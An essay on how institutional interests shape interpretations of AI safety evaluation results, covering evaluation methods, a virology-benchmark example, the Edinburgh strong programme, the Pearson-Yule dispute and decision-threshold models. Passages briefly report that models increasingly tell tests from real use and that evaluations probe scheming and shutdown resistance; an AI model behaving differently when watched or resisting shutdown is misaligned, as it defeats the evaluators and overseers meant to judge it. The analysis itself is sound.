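# How institutional interests shape the interpretation of AI safety evaluation results

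## What an evaluation result shows and who gains from each reading

AI companies, government bodies and independent groups test AI models for abilities and tendencies that could do harm, such as helping someone make a virus, breaking into computer networks, deceiving users or resisting shutdown. These tests, called safety evaluations, are meant to help people judge the harm a model could cause. Each test produces a record, such as a score, a rate or a transcript of what the model did. A claim about the result that goes beyond this record is a reading. Readings affect whether a company sells a model, whether a government writes a new rule and whose warnings the public believes. The organisations that offer them therefore often stand to gain or lose money, influence, access or reputation, and such a stake is an institutional interest. It is an open question how far these interests distort the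 readings, and how an outsider could tell.

### Kinds of evaluation and where the results appear

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries, from propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to try. On this account, one failed attempt does not prove that the capability is absent.

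Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) start from a standard model of exam performance, in which the chance of success on a task is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For propensities, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only within a band. For example, a model might be offered $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the $10, and on average both do worse than the middle option, which is worth $15. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also criticise most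 propensity tests for reducing behaviour to a single rate, such as "the model deceives in 10% of cases", because that rate depends on the mix of situations chosen for the test.

Testers usually do more than ask a model a question and record the answer. They also use prompting, tools and training to bring out a behaviour or ability, which is called elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list of methods: extra training on the task, optimised prompts, several agents working together, and whatever tools raise performance most, with a level of effort that real attackers could match. People often argue about how much elicitation to use. Too little makes a model look safer than it is, but if testers use a lot, others can object that the testers made the model misbehave.

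Companies publish results in system cards, which report tests of a model they are releasing, and in risk reports, which give their case for how dangerous their models are. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also publish reports. OpenAI describes three forms of outside work on its models: independent tests, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Governments contribute through AI safety institutes, which Lawfare describes as government-backed scientific offices. It counts ten, of which only the EU AI Office is a regulator.

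### From a score to a policy

In educational testing, validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this principle, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. The same score can support one claim well and another hardly at all. In safety debates, the claims usually form a chain from the score to the trait behind it, then to behaviour outside the test, the size of the risk, and finally what someone should do.

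Inferring a trait from a score requires a theory of that trait. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes an account of what being capable at the task means. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Steph Batalis gives the example of a person who cannot name the capital of Laos but may still pick Vientiane from a list of four cities. More questions of the same sort will not settle which trait produced the answers. Reynolds (2026) illustrates this with legal questions in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A run of right answers is consistent with both "reasons well about law" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources", and the two descriptions predict different results only on cases that the test leaves out.

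Even if the trait is real, a reader who uses the result to predict behaviour outside the test must assume that nothing important changes between the test and ordinary use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries, gives reasons to doubt this. It reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also cites a study in which extra training to make models sound warm raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, while benchmark scores stayed about the same.

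Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a virology score measures neither. Estimating the risk also requires knowing roughly how many people want to make a pathogen, what else stops them, and how much they could already do without the new model. The risk that the new model adds is called its marginal risk.

How to respond to a risk is partly a question of values. Two governments could agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. They could also disagree about whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model or to release a dangerous one.

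Sound support for each link is still not enough. Reynolds writes the problem as

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Good evidence for each of two inferences does not by itself justify chaining them, because the conclusion of the first may differ from the premise of the second. For example, a study of "the model" may test the bare system, while a study of "the product" tests that system with search tools and a human checker. Reynolds gives a commercial example. Vendors of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up documents before answering, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

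### One virology score, three readings

A hypothetical model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about how to fix failed virology laboratory experiments, while human experts answer 40%.

Readers who find the result reassuring accept that the model knows a lot of virology. They argue that releasing it changes little, because making a virus also takes training, equipment and supplies, and because other models on the market score about as well. They also assume that attackers are limited by practical skill rather than knowledge, and that the right comparison is with models people already have.

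An alarmed reader concludes that anyone with a laptop can now consult something better than a virologist, that many more people could therefore make a pathogen, and that the company should withhold the model. This follows only if a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, and if novices can get expert answers from the model and act on them.

The dismissive reader rejects the first step of the inference, arguing that the score does not measure knowledge of virology. The training data may have included similar questions, or the answer format may give too much away. This reader often adds that the company publicises the number because a frightening model sounds like a powerful one, but the company's motive does not support the claim about what the score measures.

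The figures of 60 and 40 can't settle which reading is right, but other evidence can. New questions with open-ended answers would test the dismissive premise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides evidence on the alarmed premise. It reports that novices with AI averaged 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a real benchmark of this kind, against 0.051 for novices with ordinary internet access. This result measures help with answering questions, not with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

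Those who read that result as reassuring cannot rely on it either. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The same choice of premises arises in real reports. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 52% on 107 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI notes that the test does not directly assess success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work there. It rates Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means no material change relative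 to comparable open-weight models. Beam tied for third of 13 models on that test and came first on a companion test about human pathogens, so the rating depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters. On both tests, that model scored at or below other open models but roughly level with human experts, and both comparisons are accurate. A marginal-risk baseline is defensible, but if every developer measures itself against the current field, the whole field can become more dangerous without any single release counting as a material change.

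### Who gains from which reading

Almost every party to these debates can gain from reassurance and from alarm, though seldom equally.

| Party | Gain from a reassuring reading | Gain from an alarming reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company that built the model | Earlier release, sales, less regulation | A name for powerful technology and for candour |
| Rival companies | A precedent for their own releases | Delay or bad publicity for a competitor |
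| Third-party evaluators | Goodwill and continued access | Attention, funding, demand for more tests |
| Safety campaigners | Evidence that precautions work | Support for new rules, vindication |
| Sceptics of AI risk | An argument against regulation, vindication | New material for the charge of hype |
| Governments | Growth and a lead over other countries | Grounds for new powers and budgets |
| The press | A story about exaggerated fears | A more dramatic story |

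These incentives follow from each party's position, but that doesn't show that anyone acts on them. Some are still well documented. Tech Policy Press makes the common complaint that the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and that governments face a similar trade-off when they see AI as a strategic contest.

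Companies also have reasons to frighten people. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht observes that findings of scheming and planning ability help a company that says it is on the way to artificial general intelligence. A warning about cyberattacks also implicitly advertises the model's skill with computers. A company can try to appear both capable and safe in the same document. Reflection AI, for example, advertises "frontier level reasoning" in the opening summary of a document that rates its model Limited in all four categories of severe risk. The statements are compatible, since a model can be impressive without being more dangerous than comparable models, but buyers will care about the first and regulators about the second. Anyone who wants to explain a company's reading by its interests must therefore say beforehand which interest should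 prevail, because otherwise the explanation would fit whatever the company says.

Evaluators also face conflicting pressures. Pre-release testing depends on companies volunteering access, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "you have to stay on their good side." This encourages evaluators to report results mildly. Leicht describes an opposing incentive, because striking results do well with the media, with company founders and on social media. Many prominent evaluators also share funders with groups that campaign for evaluations as a policy tool.

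### Four places where interests can act

Institutional interests can influence what people test, what they publish, how they read a result, and how they discount other people's results. The picture of a model's dangers can therefore be slanted even when the results are read fairly.

Incentives and access shape which tests are run, before there are any results to interpret. Leicht argues that dramatic capability findings attract more attention than careful propensity work, since a headline about a model that schemes 1% of the time is almost as good as one about a model that schemes 50% of the time. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. An evaluator under those conditions can report its results fairly and still miss what a longer test would have found.

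Decisions about what to publish are harder to judge from outside. Developers know how their models did on internal tests and what safety problems came up in training, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding evidence: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but either could also be used to withhold an embarrassing result. Anthropic's response is to give METR employee-like access and let it publish its own conclusions. Without such an arrangement, outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

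People can often interpret a published result in very different ways. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that viewers can see as either animal. Evaluators report that a model does X under conditions Y. People who already worried about X take the report as confirmation, and people who did not worry point to Y, arguing, for example, that the model schemed because someone prompted it to. Leicht thinks both responses are often too simple, since the ability to do X may be an ordinary by-product of general progress, and real users also give models strange prompts. *Rigor in AI* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a habit among researchers of treating the meaning of their results, and what people should do about them, as self-evident.

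Readers also weigh a result by who produced it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on evaluators over close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Bak-Coleman, a sceptic who calls predictions of AI-caused extinction "crank claims", objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) to evaluators' ties to both that movement and industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties are a fair reason to examine a result more closely, but they do not show which way it errs. Evaluators might exaggerate risks to please funders who fear AI, or they might be lenient towards friends.

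Doubt about evaluations comes from more than one camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from AI safety with papers from AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. The theme that safety claims must be justified before they count as evidence appeared in about 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. People who share this general standard can still apply it selectively, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how easy that would be. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Readers could cite the industry funding if they dislike the trial's reassuring headline, or the biosecurity funding if they dislike its warnings about later models.

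## Interest-based explanations of scientific belief and their critics

In the 1970s a small group at the University of Edinburgh began to explain scientific beliefs by social causes, including the interests of the scientists who held them. The group studied the histories of statistics, genetics and phrenology, but its members and their critics debated most of the same problems that arise when someone claims that an AI company interprets a test result in the way that suits it.

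### The strong programme

The group taught at Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit. David Bloor was its philosopher, Barry Barnes its sociologist and Steven Shapin its historian. Bloor called their approach the strong programme and gave it four principles in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991), a book whose first edition appeared in 1976:

- Causality. Sociologists look for the conditions that bring beliefs about. Social conditions are some of these, and other kinds of cause work alongside them.
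- Impartiality. True and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures.
- Symmetry. The same types of cause explain both sides of each pair.
- Reflexivity. The same patterns of explanation must apply to sociology itself.

A historian who explains every scientific success by the evidence and every failure by prejudice is impartial in Bloor's sense, because both get an explanation, but breaks the symmetry principle. Earlier sociologists mostly worked this way. Ambrogi Alvarez (1996) writes in *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies* that Bloor called his programme "strong" to distinguish it from the weaker view that social factors only distort beliefs.

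Bloor says in Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007) that symmetry required only equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. Critics often took it to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. Bloor also calls it indefensible to read the programme as a claim that scientists ignore the evidence.

According to Ylikoski's *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (2001), Barnes developed his account of interests against a "contemplative" picture of knowledge, in which disinterested people perceive the world and report it, and interests matter only when they disturb the process. Barnes held that people produce knowledge in order to do things. They take theories, methods and analogies from their culture and develop the ones that help with their goals. Interests therefore play a part in good science as well as bad. They can lead researchers to study something that would otherwise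 have been neglected, or bring in funding for the work.

In Ylikoski's analysis, a person's interests are whatever in their situation helps them achieve their goals. The goals need not be selfish, so a safety campaigner who wants to save humanity has interests in the same sense as a shareholder. People can also be wrong about their interests. Groups have interests if they have goals, but a group can pursue a collective interest only if its members can act together. Firms and states are usually organised well enough to do this, but social classes usually aren't. In this respect, interest-based explanation is easier to apply to an AI company than to the cases the Edinburgh sociologists studied.

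Barnes saw limits to what interests could explain. He and Donald MacKenzie, another Edinburgh sociologist, studied a quarrel over heredity between the biometricians, who measured continuous traits such as height, and the early followers of Mendel. The two sociologists first looked for differences in evidence, training and skill, and turned to wider social interests only when these differences seemed too small to account for the quarrel.

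### Pearson and Yule on measuring association

MacKenzie also tried to carry an interest explanation into mathematics, where it might seem least likely to work. His subject was a dispute between the statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule over how to measure the association between two yes-or-no variables, such as vaccination and survival. Suppose that 200 people catch smallpox, with these invented results:

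| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 80 | 20 |
| Unvaccinated | 20 | 80 |

Call the four counts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading along the rows. In 1900 Yule proposed the coefficient

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

which is 0 if vaccination makes no difference and 1 if no vaccinated person dies. Here it is 0.88. Yarnold (2016), in *Novometric Statistical Analysis and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, associates Yule with a different measure, the phi coefficient:

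$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

For this table phi is 0.60. Both formulas use only the four counts and treat the categories as real divisions.

Pearson supposed that a continuous quantity lies behind each category. Death, for instance, might mark the point at which the severity of the disease passes some threshold. He assumed that the two hidden quantities follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) and worked out what correlation between them would produce the observed table. Statisticians call the answer the tetrachoric correlation. The calculation is laborious in general, but when both variables split the sample in half, as they do here, it reduces to

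$$r_t = \sin\left(\frac{\pi \varphi}{2}\right)$$

which gives 0.81. So the same 200 patients yield 0.60, 0.81 or 0.88, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, objected to Pearson's method of measuring association, which assumes a continuous scale behind the categories in a table. People who die of smallpox are all equally dead, he argued, so a scale of deadness is an invention, and the table gives no way to check it. Pearson had published the method twelve years earlier, as he recalls in *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates* (1912). He and David Heron published a reply of more than 150 pages in 1913. They objected, among other things, that Yule's coefficient $Q$ changes with where the line between categories is drawn, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Both objections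 are sound, and which matters more depends on what the coefficient is for.

MacKenzie's explanation, in *Statistical Theory and Social Interests* (1978), starts from that question. Pearson studied heredity and wanted to know whether intelligence runs in families as strongly as height does. He could measure the heights of brothers and calculate an ordinary correlation, which was about 0.5. For intelligence he had only the judgements of teachers, who had sorted children into categories, so he needed a correlation for the categories that he could compare with the one for height. The tetrachoric correlation allows that comparison if its assumptions hold, but phi doesn't. If two hidden quantities have a correlation of 0.5 and each is split at its median, phi is only 0.33. Intelligence would then look less hereditary than height merely because teachers had sorted children into two categories. Pearson's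 method gave about 0.5 for mental traits as well, and he concluded that families pass on ability much as they pass on height.

That conclusion mattered to Pearson because he was a eugenicist, who wanted to improve the population by influencing which people had more children. Yule did not share this aim. He worked on subjects such as vaccination and poor relief, and did not need one scale for all kinds of data. MacKenzie also connected eugenics with the professional middle class, whose members owed their position to education and mental skill, and whose standing rose if ability was inborn. His doctoral thesis, *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925*, cautiously suggests that one might usefully see the dispute as "generated and sustained by divergent social interests".

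In this account, the link between Pearson's coefficient and his research on heredity is well supported, because one can show exactly what the coefficient contributed to the argument. The link to class is much weaker. In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of MacKenzie's later book for the London Review of Books, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards called it an empty observation that background and early experience largely determine what motivates a person intellectually. Ylikoski reports that the Edinburgh sociologists themselves stopped using class interests as explanations after the early 1980s, because these explained little about the details of scientific episodes.

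Historians also disagree about the eugenic link. Eileen Magnello, who wrote *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, denies that Pearson's statistics grew out of eugenics, while the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics* finds traces of eugenics in correlation and related measures even now. Magnello could be right about the origins of Pearson's methods in general, and MacKenzie could still be right about why Pearson fought for this one. A rival to both accounts is that people tend to defend their own inventions whatever their politics, and by 1912 Pearson and his opponent had each been defending his for twelve years.

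### Laudan against symmetry

The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the symmetry principle in *The Pseudo-Science of Science?* (1981). He was willing to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, because people in the past had no independent way to know which of their theories were true, so truth can't have caused their beliefs. But he argued that rational and irrational beliefs have different causes, since a person who accepts a theory after examining the evidence and considering alternatives has gone through a different process from a person who accepts it because it is comforting. Laudan added that whether all beliefs have the same types of cause must be established by research, not assumed as a principle.

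Barnes and Bloor answered in 1982 that calling a belief rational does not explain why anyone holds it, because one still has to ask why particular people at a particular time counted the reasons for it as good ones. They also pointed out that the two sides in a dispute face the same world, so the world by itself cannot explain why they disagree. Fehér (1996), in *Bad Arguments Against a Good Case*, sides with Bloor and argues that Laudan's case against symmetry is fallacious.

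Ylikoski resolves part of the disagreement by distinguishing an agent's own reasons from a later philosopher's verdict on whether those reasons were good. The reasons are among the causes of what the agent does, which no Edinburgh sociologist denied, but the verdict has no causal power. Laudan still has a substantial point. Two people who face the same world may have seen different data or may trust different instruments, and Ylikoski accepts that such differences need not stem from interests. For example, someone who has found the test questions in a model's training data will give a high score less weight than someone who has read only the score, and no interest is needed to explain the difference.

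Symmetry works well as a rule about where to look. Ylikoski describes a habit, which other sociologists had documented, of treating one's own view as the natural result of the evidence and attributing an opponent's to career, money or incompetence. The habit serves to discredit opponents as well as to explain their views, and disputes over AI tests give both sides many chances to indulge it. Critics who attribute a company's reassuring reading to its sales should ask how their own alarm affects their donations and reputation, and company staff who attribute the critics' alarm to those interests should ask how their own reading affects sales. They may find that evidence explains one reading and interest explains the other, and Laudan was right that the symmetry principle cannot rule this out in advance.

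### Whether analysts construct the interests they cite

Steve Woolgar, a sociologist of science, objected from the opposite direction. He belonged to a movement that *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* calls microlevel, because its members studied how scientists produce knowledge day to day rather than how large social forces influence them. In *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science* (1981), Woolgar complained that the Edinburgh sociologists treated scientific facts as constructed by people but took interests as given.

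MacKenzie's case illustrates Woolgar's worry. Pearson was a eugenicist, a socialist, a philosopher of science, the head of a laboratory and the inventor of a coefficient. An analyst who knows what Pearson concluded can choose whichever of these fits best and present it as the cause. If the main evidence that an interest influenced him is the belief it is supposed to explain, the explanation is circular. Woolgar also objected that such accounts turn scientists into "interest dopes", driven by their social position.

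Barnes and MacKenzie replied in the same journal that attributing interests is ordinary empirical work, fallible like other historical work, and that everyone who explains human action, including Woolgar, has to do something similar. Ylikoski similarly argues that every explanation takes something as given, which another study can explain. Explaining beliefs by interests also doesn't treat people as dopes, since on this account they know their situation and reason about it.

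These replies defend the general practice, but a particular explanation can still be circular unless there is evidence of the interest that does not depend on the disputed belief. Pearson's years of lecturing and writing on eugenics provide such evidence. For a company, researchers can examine contracts, revenue and pay before the company says anything about the test.

Critics also raised a regress problem, which Bloor discusses in the afterword to *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. To act on an interest, a person must judge which theory would serve it. Either evidence settles that judgement, in which case evidence can settle other questions too, or a further interest settles it, and the same problem arises again. Bloor answered that interests sometimes cause people to think in certain ways without any reflection. This stops the regress, but anyone who makes this claim still has to explain how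 an interest causes a belief. The experiments on motivated reasoning are an attempt to do so.

Michel Callon and John Law were less hostile in *On Interests and Their Transformation* (1982). They accepted that interests matter but denied that people have them ready-made. In their account, much of what scientists do is persuade other people about what those people's interests are. Callon's later paper *Some elements of a sociology of translation* describes three marine biologists who wanted to restock the scallops in the French bay of St Brieuc. They told the local fishermen that their real interest lay in protecting the young scallops and having larger catches later. The fishermen's representatives agreed, but some fishermen fished the protected scallops anyway. An analyst who had listed conservation as the fishermen's interest would have mistaken the biologists' hopes for a fact about the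 fishermen.

The same could happen with AI companies. A law that requires outside testing costs a company money, but it may also keep smaller rivals out of the market. Which of these the company treats as its interest depends on who wins the argument inside the firm, and that may change within a year. Shapin replied to this criticism that the Edinburgh approach was always based on the assumption that people pursue goals in changing situations, so it could account for changing interests. That seems right, but it means that anyone offering an interest-based explanation has to show what an organisation took its interest to be at the time, rather than deduce it from the kind of organisation it is.

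### A belief's origin and its truth

Even if an interest explanation is correct and Pearson did favour his coefficient because it helped eugenics, that doesn't show whether the coefficient is good. Judging a claim by its origin is the genetic fallacy. Amsterdamski gives the example of psychoanalysts who trace the theory of relativity to Einstein's family complexes. Physicists can ignore such explanations when they ask whether the theory is true.

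The Edinburgh sociologists agreed. Barnes wrote that ideas outlast the interests that produced them, so an ideology may later become science. The tetrachoric correlation is an example, since researchers with no sympathy for eugenics still use it. MacKenzie denied that having a goal makes research biased or unscientific. As Freedman (2005) observes, the strong programme is exclusively descriptive, explaining why people hold beliefs without evaluating those beliefs.

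Amsterdamski also contrasts science with politics, where people immediately ask what a speaker stands to gain. A company's claims about its own models fall somewhere between the two. Readers can check a claim without considering the company's motive if it publishes its transcripts and methods, but if it publishes only a conclusion, they have to rely on its word, and the motive matters. Similarly, a used-car dealer's interest in a sale has no effect on the engine, but it gives a buyer who can't inspect the engine good reason to discount the dealer's praise. A company's interests are therefore relevant to how far readers should trust its report, but less so as more of the evidence becomes public.

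Reflexivity is a harder version of the same issue, because if interests shape what people believe, they also shape what sociologists believe about interests. Callon noted that sociologists argue as endlessly as the scientists they study, even over whether to speak of classes and interests or of norms and institutions. He thought it odd to use such contested explanations to judge natural science. Some philosophers went further and said that the strong programme refutes itself, because if social causes produce all beliefs, they also produce belief in the programme, so nobody has reason to accept it.

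Bloor replied that the charge of self-refutation assumes that a belief with social causes must be false or unjustified, which he denies. Without that assumption, the strong programme can apply to itself without undermining itself. The reply works, but it also means that interest explanations can't refute a belief, which is what many people want them to do. Anyone who says "they would say that, since they profit from it" as a refutation is relying on the assumption Bloor rejected, and their own claims are open to the same objection. People who expose the interests of AI companies often have books to sell, grants to renew or a cause to advance. By Bloor's reasoning, this doesn't make them wrong, any more than the companies' interests make the companies wrong.

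### Diverse criticism and shared standards

The strong programme thus offers no way to distinguish an interpretation that interests have distorted from one they have only prompted. Two philosophers have tried to make this distinction without returning to the ideal of the disinterested observer.

Longino (1996) argues that data alone do not determine which hypothesis they support. Scientists connect data to hypotheses with background assumptions, so the same data can count as evidence for different hypotheses in different contexts. For example, whether the virology score discussed earlier is alarming depends on whether readers assume that attackers lack knowledge or practical skill. Personal and institutional preferences can enter through these assumptions unnoticed, especially when everyone involved shares them. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with different points of view, who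 are more likely to notice the assumptions.

Objectivity on this account belongs to communities and comes in degrees. In a later book, *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino says a community needs four things: recognised places for criticism, members who change their views in response to it, public standards that critics can appeal to, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, in which people may have more authority because of their knowledge but not because of their power or wealth. AI evaluation does poorly on several of these. Critics cannot challenge an assumption about transcripts they have never seen, and a company that answers criticism with a press statement has not engaged with it. Having many evaluators also gives little protection if they share funders, friends and assumptions.

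A wealthy party can exploit Longino's proposal by paying for criticism, since a community that must respond to every objection will spend its time on the ones that were bought. Her conditions also require the buyers to answer criticism and change their views, but somebody has to enforce this. Criticism is also slow, and a company may release a model weeks after testing it. Finally, judging whether a community meets the conditions doesn't establish whether any particular interpretation of a result is biased.

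In *Bias and Values in Scientific Research* (2009), Torsten Wilholt calls an individual result biased when it unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it over other possible results, and then asks what "unduly" means. One of his examples is bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that imitates the hormone oestrogen. Some industry-funded researchers tested it on a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen and found no harm. It is hard to say which rule of logic they broke, even though their choice of rat looks like an obvious trick. Every experiment balances the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real danger (philosophers call this inductive risk), and no rule of logic determines the right balance.

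Wilholt's solution appeals to the conventions that research communities adopt for significance levels, controls and suitable test animals, partly so that scientists can rely on each other's results without checking every choice. Bias of this kind means breaching those conventions in a way that makes the preferred result more likely. An outsider can check for it by comparing what the researchers did with what their field expects, without having to know their motives.

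The proposal also bears on a dispute about whether values belong in science. Sikorski (2024) argues that they don't belong in the justification of results, because anyone who allows them there must also accept bias in favour of a funder as legitimate. Wilholt can answer that values may help a community choose its standards, but no researcher may then privately adjust those standards to suit a sponsor.

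However, if an industry has shaped a field's conventions, a study can follow all of them and still favor the industry, so the conventions themselves need the sort of criticism that Longino describes. In a young field, the problem is instead that there may be no convention to breach. Evaluators of AI models, for example, haven't settled how much elicitation to use or which baseline to compare a model with. Wilholt's criterion therefore applies to a company that departs from its own published procedure or from the method it used on its last model, but not to one that makes a convenient choice where the field has no agreed standard.

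### A test for interest explanations

These debates suggest four questions to ask anyone who explains an interpretation by the interests behind it. MacKenzie's account of Pearson and Yule illustrates how hard these questions are to answer well.

An interest explanation should predict who will hold which reading. Naming the interest beforehand avoids Woolgar's circle, but the prediction must also differ from what one would expect without the interest. Suppose a company with a stake in reassurance will always give a reassuring reading. If 90% of competent readers with no stake also find the result reassuring, the company's reading is only $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ times as likely under the interest explanation as without it, so it is almost no evidence for that explanation. If only 20% of them do, the ratio is 5. An interest explanation therefore needs a comparison group, which accusations of bias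 usually lack. MacKenzie's two protagonists are a very small sample. His account would be stronger if eugenicists outside Pearson's circle also preferred the tetrachoric correlation, and if colleagues of Pearson who had no interest in eugenics did not.

An interest-based explanation needs to name the mechanism by which an interest shaped a belief or statement. Ylikoski distinguishes actions that serve an interest from actions taken in pursuit of it. If a result is convenient only by accident, the interest does not explain it. People cannot simply decide what to believe, so interests must influence beliefs indirectly. They may do so through wishful thinking or by directing the search for evidence, as when a company looks hard for flaws in an unwelcome result but accepts a welcome one. People do choose their public statements, so an organisation can publicly commit to a claim that many of its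 staff doubt. Each mechanism leaves different traces. Uneven checking would show up in records of which results staff re-ran, and a gap between belief and statement would show up in internal messages. Pearson's case has an unusually clear mechanism, because his research on heredity needed a coefficient that phi could not replace.

One person speaking against their own interest does not refute a claim about tendencies, just as one healthy smoker does not refute the link between smoking and cancer, but many such cases should lower confidence in the claim. The danger is that someone defending an interest-based explanation will rescue it by finding a second interest, such as a company's wish to look powerful or candid. Yule is a mildly awkward case for MacKenzie's explanation. He had begun his career as Pearson's assistant, and attacking a powerful former patron was not an obvious way to advance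 it. One can reply that Yule had his own coefficient to defend, but this replaces MacKenzie's social interest with a professional one.

People's beliefs may also influence where they choose to work. Those who think AI is manageable may be more willing to work for a company that builds it, and those who think it could kill everyone may prefer a group that campaigns against it. Staff at the two organizations would then interpret the same test result differently even if neither employer had changed anyone's mind. The Science Studies Unit itself seems to be an example of this kind of selection. Its founders agreed on a scientific, causal approach, and Bloor told Briatte that the Unit's first head, David Edge, probably "filtered out those he wanted" when he made the appointments. To distinguish selection from the influence of interests, researchers need to know what people thought before they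 joined, and whether their interpretations shift when they change employer or when the employer's incentives change.

Evidence that staff held their beliefs before they joined would show that they did not adopt them to suit their employer, but the institution's interests could still shape how it interprets results. Ylikoski counts filtering as a form of interest explanation, and an employer can hire, promote and listen to people whose sincere views suit it. The organisation's interpretation would then depend on its interests, even though each of these people would interpret the results the same way in any other job.

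## Models of bias without false data

Simple mathematical models show how an organisation can arrive at a convenient interpretation of its results even if all its staff are sincere and all its data are genuine. Its interests can affect how much evidence people demand before they act and which results reach the reader.

### When a danger is probable enough to act on

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) recounts his example that a manufacturer needs to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

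The same reasoning applies to a company that thinks its new AI model is dangerous with probability $p$. Holding back a harmless model is a false alarm, and releasing a dangerous one is a miss. The expected cost of holding back is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$ and the expected cost of releasing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so holding back is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

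If a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 10, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.1. Two bodies that each use a different one of these thresholds will reach opposite verdicts when both believe the probability is 0.3. They may have read the same transcripts in the same way, but an outsider who hears only the verdicts will probably think they disagree about the evidence.

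This formula assigns no loss to correct decisions. Kaivanto and Steel use a fuller version, in which the loss from a miss is how much worse it is to overlook a danger than to catch it. In medicine, the difference is small if a disease has no treatment. A company can make a similar argument about marginal risk. If rivals already sell equally dangerous models, and withholding this one would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the loss from a miss falls from 9 to 0.9, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 0.3 would then release the model, although nothing about the test has changed.

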